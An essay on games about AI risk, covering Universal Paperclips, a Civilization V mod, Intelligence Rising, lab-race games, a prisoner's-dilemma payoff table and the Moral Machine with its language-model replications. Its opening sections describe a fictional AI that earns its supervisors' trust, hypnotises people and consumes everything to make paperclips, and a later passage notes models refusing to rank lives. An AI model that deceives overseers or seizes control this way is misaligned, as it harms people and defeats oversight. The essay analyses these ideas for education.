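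The second ending takes the idea of basic drives to its conclusion. The machine has protected and improved itself throughout the game because that produced more paperclips. Once its own body is the last source of wire, it must destroy itself to make more, and the player who has spent hours building it has to carry this out.

### What it is like to be the machine

Lantz believes that the game does more than illustrate the orthogonality thesis. He thinks any absorbing game lets a player experience first-hand "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Chess players, for example, have no reason outside chess to trap a king. The person playing Universal Paperclips is intelligent but keeps clicking to make paperclips despite knowing that they are worthless.

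In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Players of Lantz's game show the same thing, because they apply their ordinary cunning to a goal they didn't choose. But the people in Yudkowsky's example want the money, while the players, as Lantz says, want to have fun, and they can close the tab. The thesis is about a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake and has nothing else to go back to.

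Yudkowsky played an early version and said he lost some hours to it. He told Wired that the game gets the machine's behaviour right. The machine is strategic, builds the HypnoDrones but holds them back until it is ready, and is too clever to start a long war with humanity. He also thinks it is important for people to understand what it is like to be something so far from human. Since he helped to develop the theory, his approval is good evidence that the game presents it faithfully, but not that real machines would behave this way. The game also leaves out what he considers the original lesson, that a machine may end up with a goal nobody gave it. The button on the first screen is labelled "Make Paperclip", and the player never learns how the machine got its goal.

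Schmalzer's article in Eludamos, a journal of game studies, gives the fullest account of how a player might come to think like the machine. In most games the story hides the computer, so a player of Super Mario Bros. sees a plumber rather than numbers and code. In Universal Paperclips the character is also a computer, so the story matches the machinery. Schmalzer also draws on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of gambling, which describes the "machine zone", slot-machine gamblers' term for a trance in which their worries and even their bodies seem to fade away. He argues that steadily rising numbers draw players into a similar state, in which they follow the rule "make paperclips" as the program does, and he calls the result machinic thinking.

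He then qualifies this by pointing out that players reach the computer only through a screen, a mouse and words that people can read, while the computer needs none of these for its own processing. Players get a sense of how it works but never its point of view. He concludes that the game is partly about the relationship between people and computers, which seems right. His evidence for the trance is weaker, consisting of his own analysis and the headlines of three reviews that call the game addictive. Gamblers in a trance also may not be thinking like a machine.

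*Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay from the digital art organisation Rhizome, gives the player a different role. After a few hours, the essayist felt less like the AI than like "an amateur researcher" who lends a boxed AI some processing power so that it can rehearse human extinction. This reading fits the first stage well, where the machine can't grow unless somebody keeps clicking. Unlike Lantz's account, it also makes the player responsible, because someone who helps a machine could refuse. The essay also calls the thought experiment a horror story about accumulation and complains that Bostrom never examines the economic system behind the race to build AI.

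The essayist also doubts that such a capable machine would misunderstand what its makers meant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites a similar objection from other critics, that maximising paperclips is hardly a sign of intelligence, although the paper itself treats badly specified goals as a real problem. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), researchers told language models that they were a superintelligence with robot bodies and orders to make as many paperclips as possible. The models chose to make clips within reasonable limits, even when told that humanity's survival depended on the other answer. The researchers suggest that this may point to a problem with the orthogonality thesis, but grant that it doesn't rule the scenario out.

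The experiment is evidence against the idea that today's models take every order literally, but it is much weaker evidence against the thesis, which is only that a brilliant machine with a foolish goal is possible. Choosing the sensible answer shows that a model can identify what people want. Lantz's machine can do that too, or it couldn't earn their trust. The player also understands that the supervisors wouldn't want the HypnoDrones, but she releases them because the game won't continue otherwise. If players learn one thing about alignment better from the game than from an essay, it is probably this difference between understanding people's wishes and acting on them.

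### What players took from it

Wired reports that 450,000 people played the game in its first eleven days and that most of them finished it, while 50 Years of Text Games puts the total number of players at two million. Neither gives a source for its figures. A high completion rate would be impressive for a game that takes hours, although people also finish games out of compulsion.

Reviewers drew quite different lessons from the game. One Vice writer felt fear and grief while dismantling the machine and came away thinking about desire and addiction. Another, writing for Vice in the game's first days, was badly hooked and wondered what that meant about his own state of mind. How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* found that clicker games could be good. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* did use the game to explain the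 danger of AI, but the journalist could draw on Bostrom's argument, which a player who sees only the buttons may not know.

The comments on *Play as an AI who makes paperclips* (2017), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, are more revealing because people wrote them while playing. Most of the early ones are about the price of wire, how to get more memory and how to beat the Drifters. Some players also reflected on the game. One got "genuine chills" on working out what the Drifters were, and then began to cheer when the fleet destroyed them. Another had mined the whole planet and asked, "What is the lesson again?" A third wondered whether the creativity counter was a hint to quit one's job. Nobody asked these players what they had understood, and people who post about a game on its first day are unlikely to be typical.

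Bogost made Cow Clicker to show how empty games like it were, but more than 50,000 people played it in the first few months, many of them because they liked it. Lantz's players could likewise enjoy destroying the universe without learning anything about AI.

There appears to be no controlled study of what players learn from Universal Paperclips. Researchers could randomly assign people to play the game or read Bostrom's few paragraphs about paperclips, then ask everyone why a machine clever enough to cure cancer didn't realise that people would object to the rest of its plan. Anyone who answers that it knew and didn't care, rather than that it wasn't clever enough, has grasped the orthogonality thesis. Because the reading takes ten minutes and the game takes an afternoon, the game would have to produce considerably better results to justify the extra time as a teaching method.

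## Games about running an AI laboratory

In Universal Paperclips the player is the AI, and the people who built it never appear on screen. In other games she takes the builders' role, running a laboratory, company or country that wants advanced AI before its rivals get it. She decides how much effort to put into making the AI safe. Even if she cares a great deal about safety, working on it slows her down while her rivals catch up.

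### A shared risk in Civilization V

In early 2018, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a mod, an add-on that changes a game's rules, for the strategy game Civilization V. CSER studies dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation. It lists Shahar Avin as the project's manager and Shai Shapira as the developer.

In the ordinary game, each player leads a civilisation through history, and one way to win is to launch a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces the spaceship with a superintelligent AI. Certain buildings produce AI research points, and the first civilisation to collect enough wins. But every research centre, whoever owns it, also raises a single counter called AI risk. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses.

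Only safety research holds the counter back. Players can build safety labs in their own cities or pay for them in city states, according to The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*. They can also negotiate AI treaties with each other, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. Players get the technology for AI research long before the technology for making AI safe. Military AI is tempting because it strengthens an army, but it adds a lot to the counter.

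Because the civilisations share one counter, research by any of them leaves less time for all. Suppose, using invented rates, that each research centre adds one point a turn and that four civilisations own two centres each. The counter rises by eight a turn, so the world has 100 turns. If one civilisation builds two more centres, the counter rises by ten a turn and the world has 80. That civilisation has doubled its own research, and all four have lost 20 turns. Safety labs have the opposite effect, since one player spends resources on them and everyone benefits. Avin told The Verge that investing in safety is "in some sense altruistic". He was surprised by how hard it became for a player stuck between two aggressive neighbours to manage the risk, because the wars used up her resources.

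A player who is winning easily may have little reason to pursue military AI. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, the reviewer was so far ahead that military AI held no appeal, and could simply wait for the safety centres. The reviewer put much of this down to the difficulty setting, but had two other complaints. The counter shows exactly when disaster will strike, although much of the real danger comes from nobody knowing when it will. The mod also puts its explanations in the game's encyclopaedia, where the reviewer found them only after finishing. The game itself treats alignment as just a number that the player spends resources to raise, and someone who never opens the encyclopaedia learns that AI research is dangerous but not why a superintelligence might do harm.

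Avin told MIT Technology Review that his group wanted to test its own understanding of the risk in a simulated world and see how players respond to it. The mod was also meant to reach a wider audience. Mike Cook, who built Angelina, an AI that designs games, wrote that it felt more like "a branding activity for the lab". The centre gains when people worry about the things it studies, but that doesn't make the mod's rules wrong. Avin knew the mod might spread fear, and argued that players see the tools for reducing the risk as well as the risk. The evidence of what players thought of the mod is press coverage.

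### Why both sides cut safety

A small table can show the pressure these games rely on. Two laboratories, A and B, are racing to build the same AI. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to do its safety work or skip it. The first to build a safe AI gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If there is a disaster, both get nothing.

All the numbers here are invented. If both labs do the safety work, the chance of disaster is 10%, and each lab that cuts it adds 20 percentage points. If both labs make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one cuts safety work, it is first nine times out of ten.

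Each lab's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of being first, times 100. If both labs are careful, each gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. If only A cuts corners, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 and B gets 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7. If both cut corners, each gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25.

| | B does the safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
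| **A cuts it** | A 63, B 7 | A 25, B 25 |

If B is careful, A gets 45 by being careful too and 63 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A gets 7 by being careful and 25 by cutting. A does better by cutting in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore cut, and each gets 25 instead of the 45 it would have got if both had been careful. The chance of disaster rises from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab has misjudged the risk, and both could study the table together, agree that the result is terrible, and still cut safety.

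A promise alone won't help, because a lab gains 18 by breaking it, whatever the other lab does. A fine of more than 18 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only half, the fine would have to be more than 36.

The dilemma also depends on the table treating a disaster as no worse than coming second. Suppose each lab counts a disaster as a loss of 100. If B is careful, A now gets 35 by being careful and 33 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets −23 by being careful and −25 by cutting. Safety work is now better in both cases, so neither lab needs a treaty. (With these numbers, safety work becomes the better choice once a disaster counts as a loss of more than 90.) But a lab that thinks a rival's victory would be just as bad as a disaster still faces the original dilemma.

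For someone playing the Civilization mod to win, a rogue AI and a rival's victory both count as defeat, so she may as well gamble when she is behind. A real head of government would presumably consider the end of humanity worse than losing a race. The rules may therefore make players more reckless than the leaders they represent.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Players of Intelligence Rising spend much of the game negotiating, whereas the labs in the table can't talk to each other. The game grew out of free-form role-plays that Avin and others ran from 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, so the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about the world. The later version has firmer rules, though the facilitator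 still makes many decisions on the spot.

Usually four teams play, two as the governments of the United States and China and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. After negotiating, each team invents two policy actions to take and divides its researchers between projects. It might regulate a product, poach a rival's scientists, bribe someone or blockade Taiwan. It can keep its actions and research secret. All the teams commit to their choices before the facilitator works out the results, so nobody can wait to see what the others do.

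A team's position depends on its budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Research follows a "technology tree", in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it put into a project. The last level of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe.

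CSER's *Intelligence Rising* puts a typical session at about four hours, with four to twelve players. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the team spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game but that "it just doesn't work". He also says that online players tend to lose interest or start answering emails.

### Who played it, and what kept happening

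*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38: seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three others.

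In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. At least 39 games included someone from one of these groups. A typical game had 8 to 12 players and the conference games had 20 to 60, which suggests a total of roughly 400 to 750 people. Museums and browser games reach far more people, but a few of these players may one day make the kind of decision they rehearsed.

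Three facilitators separately listed the events they remembered recurring across games, then sorted their lists together. When research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. Companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but assigned most of their own researchers to getting ahead. Towards the end, they either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to share the cost. Governments were slow and mostly made policy in response to trouble that had already begun. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and military conflict never improved the outcome.

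Players agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly in only a few games. When there is a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply or cheat, and cheating is harder if the players have put effort into inspections. Usually at least one team with a lot of researchers cheats. The temptation is the same as in the payoff table, even though these players have spent the afternoon negotiating face to face. The best endings came when teams recognised the problem early, built up trust over several turns and signed agreements with strict verification, though even these endings typically depended on a dice roll.

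Some of these patterns come from the rules more than from the players. The designers say they built the game to make companies race ahead unless governments act early, so when companies repeatedly do so, it mainly shows that the design works. Behaviour that the rules don't require is more informative. For example, players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. But 21 of the games were played in Britain, 7 in the United States and only one in Asia, so this cooperation may mostly reflect how people in the West imagine China.

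The records are also thin, because facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and on reports they had written for some of the clients. The three facilitators also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they regularly shared their impressions with each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They leave the question of what players learned to a later publication. CSER says it surveys participants before and after the exercise, so a study comparing the surveys may eventually show whether playing the game changed anyone's understanding.

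### The Choice Before Us

The Choice Before Us is a browser game for people who will never be invited to a four-hour workshop. Its designer, Nick, says in *A browser game about AI safety* that he made it for the Keep the Future Human contest, run by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He hopes players who already know about alignment will pass it on to friends and relatives who have heard the word but don't see why it matters.

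The player runs a small AI laboratory, and a rival appears as it grows. The rival takes her resources if she builds too slowly, but everyone loses if she builds too fast without working on alignment. Late in the game she can support or oppose a safety framework that would bind both labs. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down, so the framework has the same effect as a large enough fine in the payoff table.

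The pressure then comes from the people who now depend on the lab's medicines and materials. The player has to keep serving these people without destroying them. She wins by building "Tool AI", limited systems that help people without replacing them. The screen may also start to malfunction as her AI grows more powerful, an effect Nick designed to make misalignment feel unsettling and real.

Unlike the Cambridge mod, this game lets players win by choosing a different kind of machine. Nick calls the game optimistic, but that optimism depends on a rule he wrote, which makes limited tools good enough. The makers of The McDonald's Videogame similarly decided that clean farming would be unprofitable.

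The evidence of how players responded is a few comments on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss alignment. One commenter enjoyed realising that the "A", the "G" and the "I" of AGI were separate things to unlock and boost. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Another had played for about a minute and expected to be confused at first, because the game had no central task as obvious as making paperclips. These commenters needed little persuading that alignment matters, so their comments can't show whether the game would work on someone unfamiliar with the subject.

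### Project Basilisk and its players

Project Basilisk is much better documented, because its developer has published what happened after release, including the embarrassing parts. The player is the chief executive of a laboratory competing to build AGI, and only the first lab to build it wins. She can cut safety work to save time, overlook where her training data came from, or ignore warning signs to keep investors happy. Avoiding these shortcuts makes it difficult to come first. Her decisions also affect the values her AI develops.

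The developer, inspired by Universal Paperclips, first thought of the game as a sermon whose moral players would find through their own actions, an approach also called procedural rhetoric. When aims conflicted, the developer put meaning first, followed by education, balance and fun.

Nearly two-thirds of the people who started the game left in less than five minutes. After the first 24 hours, less than 1% had finished it, though that share rose over the following days as people came back. The developer had designed the game to take around 80 minutes, and this was a half-finished version with the first of two planned story arcs.

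The first ratings were mostly one star. Four- and five-star ratings came later, with few scores in between. An average would have hidden this split, because a game that half its players hate and half love can get the same three stars as one that everybody finds all right. But people with strong feelings may be more likely to rate a game, and the developer wondered whether such a split is normal.

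The developer found some explanations in the logs. Players who arrived from certain websites, especially those whose visitors like odd games, got much further than others. Nearly half of the people who dropped out had clicked around for a while, apparently confused about what to do, so the developer built a tutorial. Most players then went through it, and they finished the game at four times the rate of those who didn't.

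Players who take the tutorial could be four times as likely to finish the game as those who don't, even if the tutorial had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people open the game. Of these, 300 leave before reading the first message, 100 stay but skip the tutorial, and 600 take it. Suppose also that anyone who stays has a 4% chance of finishing, with or without the tutorial. Then 24 of the 600 who took the tutorial finish, or 4%. Only 4 of the 400 who didn't take it finish, or 1%, because that group includes the 300 who left at the start.

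Something like this almost certainly happened, since the developer reports that a very large share of players left before reading the first message. Patient players are also more likely to sit through a tutorial and to finish a game. The developer could have separated the tutorial's effect from this self-selection by offering it to a random half of new players and comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who left immediately. The tutorial was a sensible answer to a problem visible in the logs and may well have helped, but the comparison can't show how much.

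The developer was also tempted to raise the completion rate by simplifying the game and softening its choices until safety and speed no longer conflicted. More people would probably have finished, but completion was a proxy for what the developer cared about, and the change would have removed the dilemma the game was meant to teach. The developer chose to keep the dilemma and reach fewer people.

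### Whether a game is worth the trouble

Another designer, who made Mineralis to lead players towards ideas from effective altruism, was quite optimistic about the game at first but has come to doubt that games are a good way to spread ideas. After a year's work, it came out on Steam, an online game shop, and received positive reviews, but only about a thousand people played the main part. The designer then interviewed ten reviewers, and none said the game had changed what they thought or did. The designer concluded that a piece of writing would take far fewer resources to deliver a message.

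Mineralis took roughly two hours of work for every player who reached the main part, counting a working year as about 2,000 hours. An essay written in a 40-hour week reaches the same ratio with 20 readers, and its author can rewrite it in an evening if it turns out to be confusing. A game also needs art, testing and marketing, none of which conveys the idea, and the designer estimates that only about one small game in a thousand stands out.

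There were only ten interviews, and Mineralis was not about AI. The designer also says that other games, such as Undertale and Final Fantasy 7, shaped their own values, mostly by prompting thoughts that developed later. Asking players whether one game changed their minds could easily miss such a slow influence. But a slow influence doesn't help a designer judge whether the next year's work will be worth it.

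The usual reply is that a rule makes a player feel a pressure that text can only describe. Someone who accepts every number in the payoff table may still be sure that she would never cut safety herself, until she plays the game and finds herself one turn behind a rival who is about to finish. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* describes a three-hour game about AI and ethics that 30 students and staff played in December 2024. One player suggested afterwards that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve. The organisers chose which remark to report, but it illustrates the point well because the player had felt the temptation and could say where it came from.

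The reply is convincing for lessons about temptation, but much less so for others. Feeling hurried doesn't teach players why a machine might pursue the wrong goal, which a paragraph can explain quite well. The approach also works only if players feel the pressure. The reviewer of the Civilization mod was too far ahead to feel any, and most people who opened Project Basilisk left before it could build up. Intelligence Rising avoids this problem by keeping people in a room with a facilitator for an afternoon, which makes sense if those people can influence AI development. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to help them see that AI development needs some coordination.

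Everyone else may have an easier option than a workshop or a year of programming. A teacher could have pairs of pupils play the game in the payoff table for sweets, choosing in secret for several rounds, and then ask them why they chose as they did. This would take ten minutes, and the pupils would have felt some of the pressure before anyone explained it.

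## The Moral Machine: a public game about whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016, lets the public decide what a machine should value, a choice that players running an imaginary AI laboratory seldom make. A driverless car is about to kill somebody, and the player decides whom. More than two million people played in the first eighteen months. The researchers published the data on their choices, but it is much less clear what the players took away from the game.

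### Thirteen dilemmas

The player sees two pictures, side by side, of a driverless car whose brakes have suddenly failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road against the signal. The car can stay on course and kill all three, or swerve and kill its own passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The player clicks on the outcome she prefers. A button opens a written description in case she can't tell what the figures are.

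A session has 13 of these dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 are split evenly among gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The software also varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat.

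At the end, a results page shows the player which character she spared most often and which she sacrificed most often. It also shows how much each of the nine factors mattered in her choices, next to the average for everyone who played before her. She can share the page with friends.

Thirteen choices are too few to judge a player's preferences reliably. A player who always lets the car drive straight on may be told that she favours women, because the men happened to be in its path in both gender dilemmas. This would happen in about a quarter of such players' sessions. The researchers can't judge any one player reliably either, but they can pool the choices of millions.

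### How the researchers measured a preference

Every dilemma mixes several factors. If players spare a child who is crossing legally, they may care about her age, the law or both. To separate these, Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each factor. This is how much the chance that players spare someone changes when that factor changes, averaged over the other factors.

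A smaller game with invented numbers shows how it works. In each dilemma, the player chooses whether the car spares a child or an old man, one of whom is crossing on red.

| | Players who spare the child | Players who spare the old man |
|---|---|---|
| **Child crosses legally, old man on red** | 90% | 10% |
| **Child crosses on red, old man legally** | 60% | 40% |

Averaged over the two rows, players spare the child 75% of the time and the old man 25%. The AMCE of being young is the difference, 50 percentage points, or 0.50. The child crosses legally in the first row and the old man does in the second, so on average players spare the pedestrian crossing legally 65% of the time and the one crossing on red 35%. The AMCE of crossing legally is 0.30.

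The average combines very different effects. Being young raises the chance of being spared by 80 percentage points for a child who obeys the signal, but by only 20 for one who doesn't. The result also depends on the mix of dilemmas. If the child had crossed legally in 80% of them, players would have spared her 84% of the time, and the AMCE would have risen to 0.68 without anyone changing their mind. The figure also doesn't show how many people hold a view. Players would spare the child 75% of the time whether three-quarters of them always spared her and the rest never did, or all of them spared her three times out of four.

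### What 40 million decisions showed

By December 2017 the site had collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for a younger group than for an older one, so when the two faced each other, players spared the younger group about three times out of four. Players moderately preferred to spare people who crossed legally. They also favoured women, the fit and people of high status, but only weakly preferred pedestrians over passengers.

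Awad and colleagues also compared characters who appeared alone. Players were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy or a pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an ordinary adult. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, but more likely to spare a criminal than a cat.

The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their nine AMCEs were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. Players there favoured the young, the high-status, women and the fit more strongly than players elsewhere, and had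 a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

Some of the differences between countries correlate with other facts about them. Players in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between rich and poor characters, and players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions spared jaywalkers less often. The more a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the more its players chose like Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. These patterns make it unlikely that the choices were just noise, but they don't explain why any particular player chose as she did. Some of the national figures are also based on little data. The country with the fewest players in the analysis had 101, and with two age dilemmas in a session, its result for age may rest on about 200 choices.

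About 586,000 players gave details about themselves. Only 27% of them were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

### What players may have learned

A thoughtful player could learn from the site that somebody has to choose a machine's values, and that other people would choose differently. The results page shows the second point quite well, because she sees her own priorities next to the average. But the car always does exactly what she tells it, so she learns nothing about how a machine might come to pursue the wrong goal, which is the central problem in Universal Paperclips.

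The 40 million decisions don't show any of this, because they record what players chose, not what they understood. Awad and colleagues set out to measure preferences, and their paper includes no test of learning. When they kept only each player's first session, before the player had seen a results page, the direction and order of the preferences stayed the same. This is weak evidence about learning, because 2.3 million people completed only about 2.9 million sessions, so most of the data would come from first sessions anyway.

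The nearest thing to evidence that players reflected on their choices comes from an optional page at the end of a session. Players who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each factor, set to the site's estimate of their priorities. In a later reply to critics, Awad and colleagues report that more than 99% of the players who saw this page moved at least one slider, 585,531 people in all. Some may have reconsidered their choices, while others were probably just correcting a poor estimate based on 13 clicks.

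The site's design would allow a better test. It randomly assigned players to get the invitation either before or after their results. Comparing the two groups' sliders could show whether seeing other people's averages changes what players say they value, provided the results page doesn't affect who accepts the invitation.

### Forced choices and equal treatment

Players can't tell the car to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this makes the Moral Machine a poor way to find out whether people want equal treatment. Having to choose between an athlete and a large man also suggests to players that a car might reasonably consider fitness.

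Bigman and Gray questioned roughly representative samples of people in the United States and Britain, about 2,350 in all. They randomly assigned some of them to a forced choice, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or the reverse. On that question, 87.7% chose to save the women. The others could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. The two results are compatible because people with no real preference may choose to save the women when forced to pick, giving the same answer as people with a firm conviction.

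Awad and colleagues reply that the wording made the third answer attractive. Only the first two options contained the word "kill." They suggest an equally accurate version of the third in which the car would kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They add that players who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference for the young.

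Bigman and Gray had already asked 843 Americans a more neutrally worded version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions but remained high on most, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who did. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans chose a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one that also considered who they were.

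The sliders help here too, because a player could express a wish for equality by leaving a slider in the middle or moving it there. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and status, although the same players had favoured high-status characters when they had to choose. The sliders for age, the law, species and the number of lives leaned clearly to one side. Each slider started at a position the site had estimated from the player's own clicks, which may have influenced these answers. Awad and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern.

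The two teams disagree less than it first seems. Both found that people want to save more lives and that most, when given the option, choose to have the car ignore gender, fitness and status. They differ mainly on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while the players who used the sliders still leaned towards saving the young.

Forcing players to choose helps researchers learn how people weigh the number of lives against the law. If the site had a third button, many players might press it every time. But a forced choice can't show whether people want a car to consider a factor at all, and an engineer would need to know that first.

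### Certain deaths and small risks

In the game, the car identifies everyone in front of it and predicts with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which advised the German transport minister, noted that no technology could then predict the harm from an accident as reliably as in the textbook cases. The commission wanted manufacturers to design cars so that such dilemmas don't arise.

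A real car would far more often have to divide small risks between people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches. If the car passes close to the cyclist, she has a 3 in a million chance of dying and the passenger has a 1 in a million chance. If it moves further out, her risk falls to 1 in a million and the passenger's rises to 2 in a million. Moving out lowers the total risk from 4 in a million to 3 in a million, but sensor data can't show whether it is fair to put the passenger at more risk.

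Awad and colleagues make this point themselves when defending their project. They argue that cars will have to distribute risk even when nobody is certain to die, and that society should agree on principles however rare the extreme cases are. They are right that this is a moral question, but it differs from the one on their website, where players never weigh one small risk against another. Someone who would save a child rather than an adult may still not want cars to drive closer to adults than to children.

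Players' views may also change once a driverless car has killed a real person. In the manuscript version of their paper, Awad and colleagues point out that they measured preferences before driverless cars had faced such dilemmas on the road.

### What a popular vote can justify

The players chose to visit the site, so self-selection affects all of these results. Awad and colleagues tested its effect by giving more weight to under-represented groups of Americans, such as women and older people. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting by age, gender, income and education can't correct for players' interest in driverless cars. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

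Even a perfect sample wouldn't show that the majority is right. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the game in which players have to choose between black and white people. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it. Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments should follow the votes either. They argue that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they find unacceptable, and that a government which gives children no priority should prepare for outrage when a car kills a child. These predictions about public reaction are useful, but they don't justify the public's preferences.

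The German commission had already ruled on several of these questions. It finished its work in June 2017, more than a year before the paper came out. Its fourteen members, who included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, spent ten months on the subject, according to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich. They put human life before animals, as the players did, and allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But they strictly prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and held that no one can program an ethically unquestionable choice between one human life and another.

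A later European Commission expert group did have the results. Its chair was Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped create the Moral Machine, and it published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* in 2020. The group counted the ban on using age and gender among the important principles that earlier bodies had laid down. It called dilemmas rare and said they were not the most urgent safety issue for these cars, partly because less automated vehicles may cause problems more often. The ban appears to defy public opinion when compared with the Moral Machine's figure for age, but much less so when compared with Bigman and Gray's.

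### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers have since given the same dilemmas, in writing, to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They can calculate a model's AMCEs as they do for a country. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be stronger. Where people had a mild preference, a model might make the same choice nearly every time.

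A year later, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) compared 52 models. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) came relatively close to human preferences.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended this to 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Most of them answered 10,000 dilemmas. He measured the distance between each model's nine AMCEs and those of the human players. The invented table can illustrate the calculation with two factors. Its players had AMCEs of 0.50 for age and 0.30 for the law, so a model with 0.90 and 0.60 differs from them by 0.40 and 0.30. Squaring these differences, adding them and taking the square root gives a distance of 0.50.

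Larger models were closer to people, but ten times as many parameters reduced the distance by only about 21%. At that rate, halving it would take roughly a thousand times as many. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type, but 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, a short period for finding a trend.

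A short distance is only a proxy for good values. A model with AMCEs of 0.10 for age and zero for the law would also be 0.50 away from the invented players, although it gives little or no weight to either factor while the first model gives them too much. Takemoto says that his measure shows how well a model matches this particular set of mostly Western players, not whether it meets a universal moral standard. A model that matched them perfectly would also favour people of high status, a preference that players rejected when given a slider.

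Language models could refuse to answer, an option human players lacked. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models in early tests often did so because of their safety training. Given what Bigman and Gray's participants said, refusing to rank people's lives isn't obviously a failure. But it makes the results harder to interpret, because the models that answer most readily don't necessarily have the clearest values.

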